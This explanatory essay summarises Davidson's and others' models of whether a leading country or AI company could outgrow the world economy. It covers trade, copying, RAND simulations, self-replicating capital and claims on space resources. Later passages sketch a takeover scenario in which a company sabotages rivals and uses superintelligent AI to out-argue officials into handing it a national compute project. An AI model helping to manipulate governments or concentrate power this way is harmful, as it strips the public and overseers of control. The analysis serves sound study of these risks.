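No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. Davidson notes that if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would then keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others. It could reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or avoid it by using the threat of withdrawal to get a better deal. If output eventually doubles every year or even every week, a short period of slower growth might seem unimportant.

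This depends on everyone losing about equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and the others with 40. If the leader's output falls to a third and the others' falls only to half, both sides end up with 20 and the leader is no longer ahead. Larger economies usually lose less by giving up trade, which favours the leader. But the leader would lose more than usual if the firms it could least easily replace, such as ASML and TSMC, were on the other side.

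In Davidson's equation, an economy with a third of the output has a third of the growth rate. If a bloc with a third of the world's output broke away while growing by 3 percent a year, its growth would slow to 1 percent, and the equation's date for infinite output would move from 33 years away to 100. The delay would be short only for a country that was already growing extremely fast.

In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson also acknowledged that a supplier such as ASML might demand a large part of the profits for its cooperation, since it could wait six months and work with the second-best AI instead. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* replied that the leader could hire away ASML's staff, buy the company or pay its suppliers to switch. Davidson answered that ASML had built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient newcomer would need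 months to catch up.

### Whether others can copy fast enough

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that others can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can buy the product and take it apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed. Even an announcement can help others catch up. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing, and Davidson thinks this made similar models much easier to build.

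Ordinary business would spread the technology further. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by combining their AI with these foreign resources. Davidson imagines American AI teaching workers in Germany to build better robots with German machines. Those robots would then build the next generation there. Each such deal would make the American company richer but lower the American share of future world output, which a company has little reason to care about.

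Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Its government would have to forbid many profitable sales. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also do it.

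The commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* thought the leader would need much less effort. People need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, so if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, a rival's copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Leaks would also become rarer once AIs rather than people held the secrets, because rivals could not bribe or hire the researchers, and a company could stop its AIs from leaking more easily than anyone can stop a whole industry of people.

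Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thought more knowledge spreads through products and publications than through spying. He also expected the followers to have good AI. Someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so AI that makes invention a hundred times faster should speed up copying at least as much.

The two then disagreed mainly about how far behind the followers' AI would be. Davidson conceded that in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. A country with the older AI might copy too slowly. But the leader's software would eventually improve more slowly, and the followers would soon have AI about as good. If industry took years to build, they would still have time to catch up. Current leads of three to seven months are similar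 to the one they discussed, but a hundredfold speed-up is far beyond the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) gives a model that helps separate the effects of copying and speed. In it, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If that fraction is a tenth, and the leader's research gains one more unit of progress a month than the follower's, the gap settles at ten units. The lead keeps growing only if the leader's monthly research advantage also keeps growing, as with a firm whose discoveries leak.

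A fixed delay in copying also leaves a follower further behind as growth speeds up. In the main scenario of Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), rich countries automate all their work over fifteen years, and poor countries do the same ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay.

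The ten-year lag is a guess based on earlier technologies. Coefficient Giving gives several reasons to expect a long lag, including the cost of the machines and low wages, which make replacing workers less worthwhile. If growth in the rich countries later slows down again, the poor countries catch up, but if it stays at a high constant rate, they remain about five times poorer than they would have been without the delay.

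### What would hold the winners together

Success would also set a precedent. Suppose 100 people hold equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson replies that a bloc might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises that its members can't break. He puts more weight on the possibility that a shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc in a way that no smaller group inside it could repeat, and on a national government's power to stop part of its country from breaking away. Another commenter doubts that a government could keep that power if a small elite owned most of the new wealth.

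Under this equation, the members have some protection, because a bloc with 51 percent of world output needs to grow about a hundredfold to reach 84 percent. Each later split with such a thin majority would require about as much growth again, and economies would probably reach some physical limit before many splits had happened.

### A larger model from RAND

Davidson's equation has no separate terms for AI, hardware or copying. Sytsma's model for the research organization RAND, in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), includes all three. It tracks how far a leading bloc is ahead of a following one in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Wide adoption generates experience that improves the AI, and extra income pays for more hardware, but the spread of knowledge tends to close the gaps.

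Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about how strong each effect is. In about a fifth of them, the gaps tended to close. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's after twenty years. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the gaps tended to close, but it made these extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, for example, the share of simulations with an extreme gap rose from 46 to 62 percent.

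These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality reinforces itself or fades as knowledge spreads. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5. Any positive value means the lead reinforces itself, so five eighths of the simulations assumed that AI would improve itself faster than others could copy it. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps.

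In nearly all of the other 4 percent, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and learn more from using it. These gaps took longer to open, and Sytsma found that the follower could sometimes prevent or delay them by acting early, but could usually do little once an intelligence explosion was under way. The model leaves out trade in goods, so it doesn't test Davidson's claim that a country or company that doesn't trade needs more than half of world output.

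### Limits to growth, and resources in space

Like Davidson's equation, Sytsma's model has only one kind of output, so more of one product can always make up for less of another. Real economies have *weak links*, tasks that hold everything else back if they don't improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* discusses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In their model, output is about 4 percent higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. The essay objects that little in the model is specific to AI. Even so, weak links would matter to a country with excellent AI, because brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production, as sceptics mentioned in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) point out.

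We can add a simple weak link to the example of the two blocs by assuming that people must still do one task in twenty. By Binder's arithmetic, each bloc could then grow about twentyfold at most. The larger bloc would reach this limit after about 32 years, when it would have 92 percent of world output. The smaller bloc would reach its own limit 16 years later, and the shares would return to 60 and 40 percent.

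Davidson also expects technology to reach limits eventually and followers to catch up, so he considers space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output might use its temporary lead to claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and it would then stay ahead after technology stopped improving.

If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, the leader would keep its lead permanently but not widen it. A country with 60 percent of world output would end up with nearly everything only if the first to arrive could take far more than its share. Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. Other countries would have a strong reason to prevent this if they saw it coming, although the leader might promise to respect their sovereignty.

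### One company against $400 trillion

Davidson's argument that a single company could outgrow the world has two steps. The company first needs a monopoly on leading AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its better products to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also win favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. By then AI would do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all the world's mental labour.

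The company must then acquire more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than everyone else has. Davidson estimates the rest of the world's capital at about $400 trillion, or four times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could buy that much, so the company would need machines that make more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it gets $1 trillion worth and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the machines double every month, nine doublings give it $512 trillion worth.

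The result depends mostly on the doubling time. The table starts with the same $1 trillion.

| Time for capital to double | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $64 trillion | $512 trillion | $4,096 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $8 trillion | $23 trillion | $64 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $4 trillion | $8 trillion | $16 trillion | 26 months |
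| 6 months | $2 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson expected an initial doubling time of about a year, close to Binder's estimate. At that speed, a company seven months ahead would increase its capital by only half before its rivals caught up. Starting with $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion would shorten the time it needed to outgrow the world from 8.6 years to 5.3. Davidson concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not.

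He later added a note that raised the odds. He had assumed that the company would start building as soon as AI could do everything people can. He now thought the calculation should use the stronger AI that would exist after AI had spent some time improving its own software. The company would then have better designs and more time to experiment with robots.

Another reply in the discussion was that the doubling time would fall. If the machines improved as the company built more of them, the doubling time might halve over every three doublings. It could then start at 2.4 months, and the company would still pass $400 trillion in nine months. Davidson came to think that the most plausible version had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time that started at one month and kept falling. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have only $16 trillion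 after six months. If it halved over every three doublings, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. Nobody has evidence about robots that improve this quickly, and Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

The example also assumes that the rest of the world's capital does not grow. If that capital doubled every year, it would reach $673 trillion after nine months, more than the company's $512 trillion. The company would still overtake the rest of the world about two weeks later, because its own capital doubles every month. Growth elsewhere would delay a slower company more. With a doubling time of six months, the company would need 8.6 years instead of 4.3 to overtake the rest of the world, and it would have to keep its monopoly throughout.

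Counting all capital in dollars also hides differences between kinds of capital. Roads and office buildings contribute little to making more robots, so the company might not need to match the full $400 trillion. Another commenter thought a company with so much skilled labour could outgrow the world with less than half of the world's capital. But a shortage of a single input, such as chips, could still stop the doubling.

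The company would also not be self-sufficient at the start. The commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* imagined it selling medicines, software and video games to pay for raw materials and labour until its own factories no longer needed outside supplies of either. Outsiders would have to keep selling to it while it worked towards no longer needing them.

### What governments might do

Davidson deliberately left military intervention out of his calculation for countries. He acknowledged that the company's government would have very strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could also make weapons. The US government had Anthropic restrict two models in 2026 because of their hacking abilities alone. Factories are much harder to hide than software, and the company would need land, mines and power stations, probably in several countries, which could tax whatever it produced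 there.

The commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* expected a company with superintelligent AI to get round this by out-arguing officials. The company might persuade the government to merge its rivals' computers into one national project, supposedly to beat China, and then run that project. Davidson thought the company's chances depended heavily on how good AI would be at persuasion and strategy.

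A country that outgrew the rest of the world might still be unable to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a lead in technology, which would probably let the leader destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could use them.
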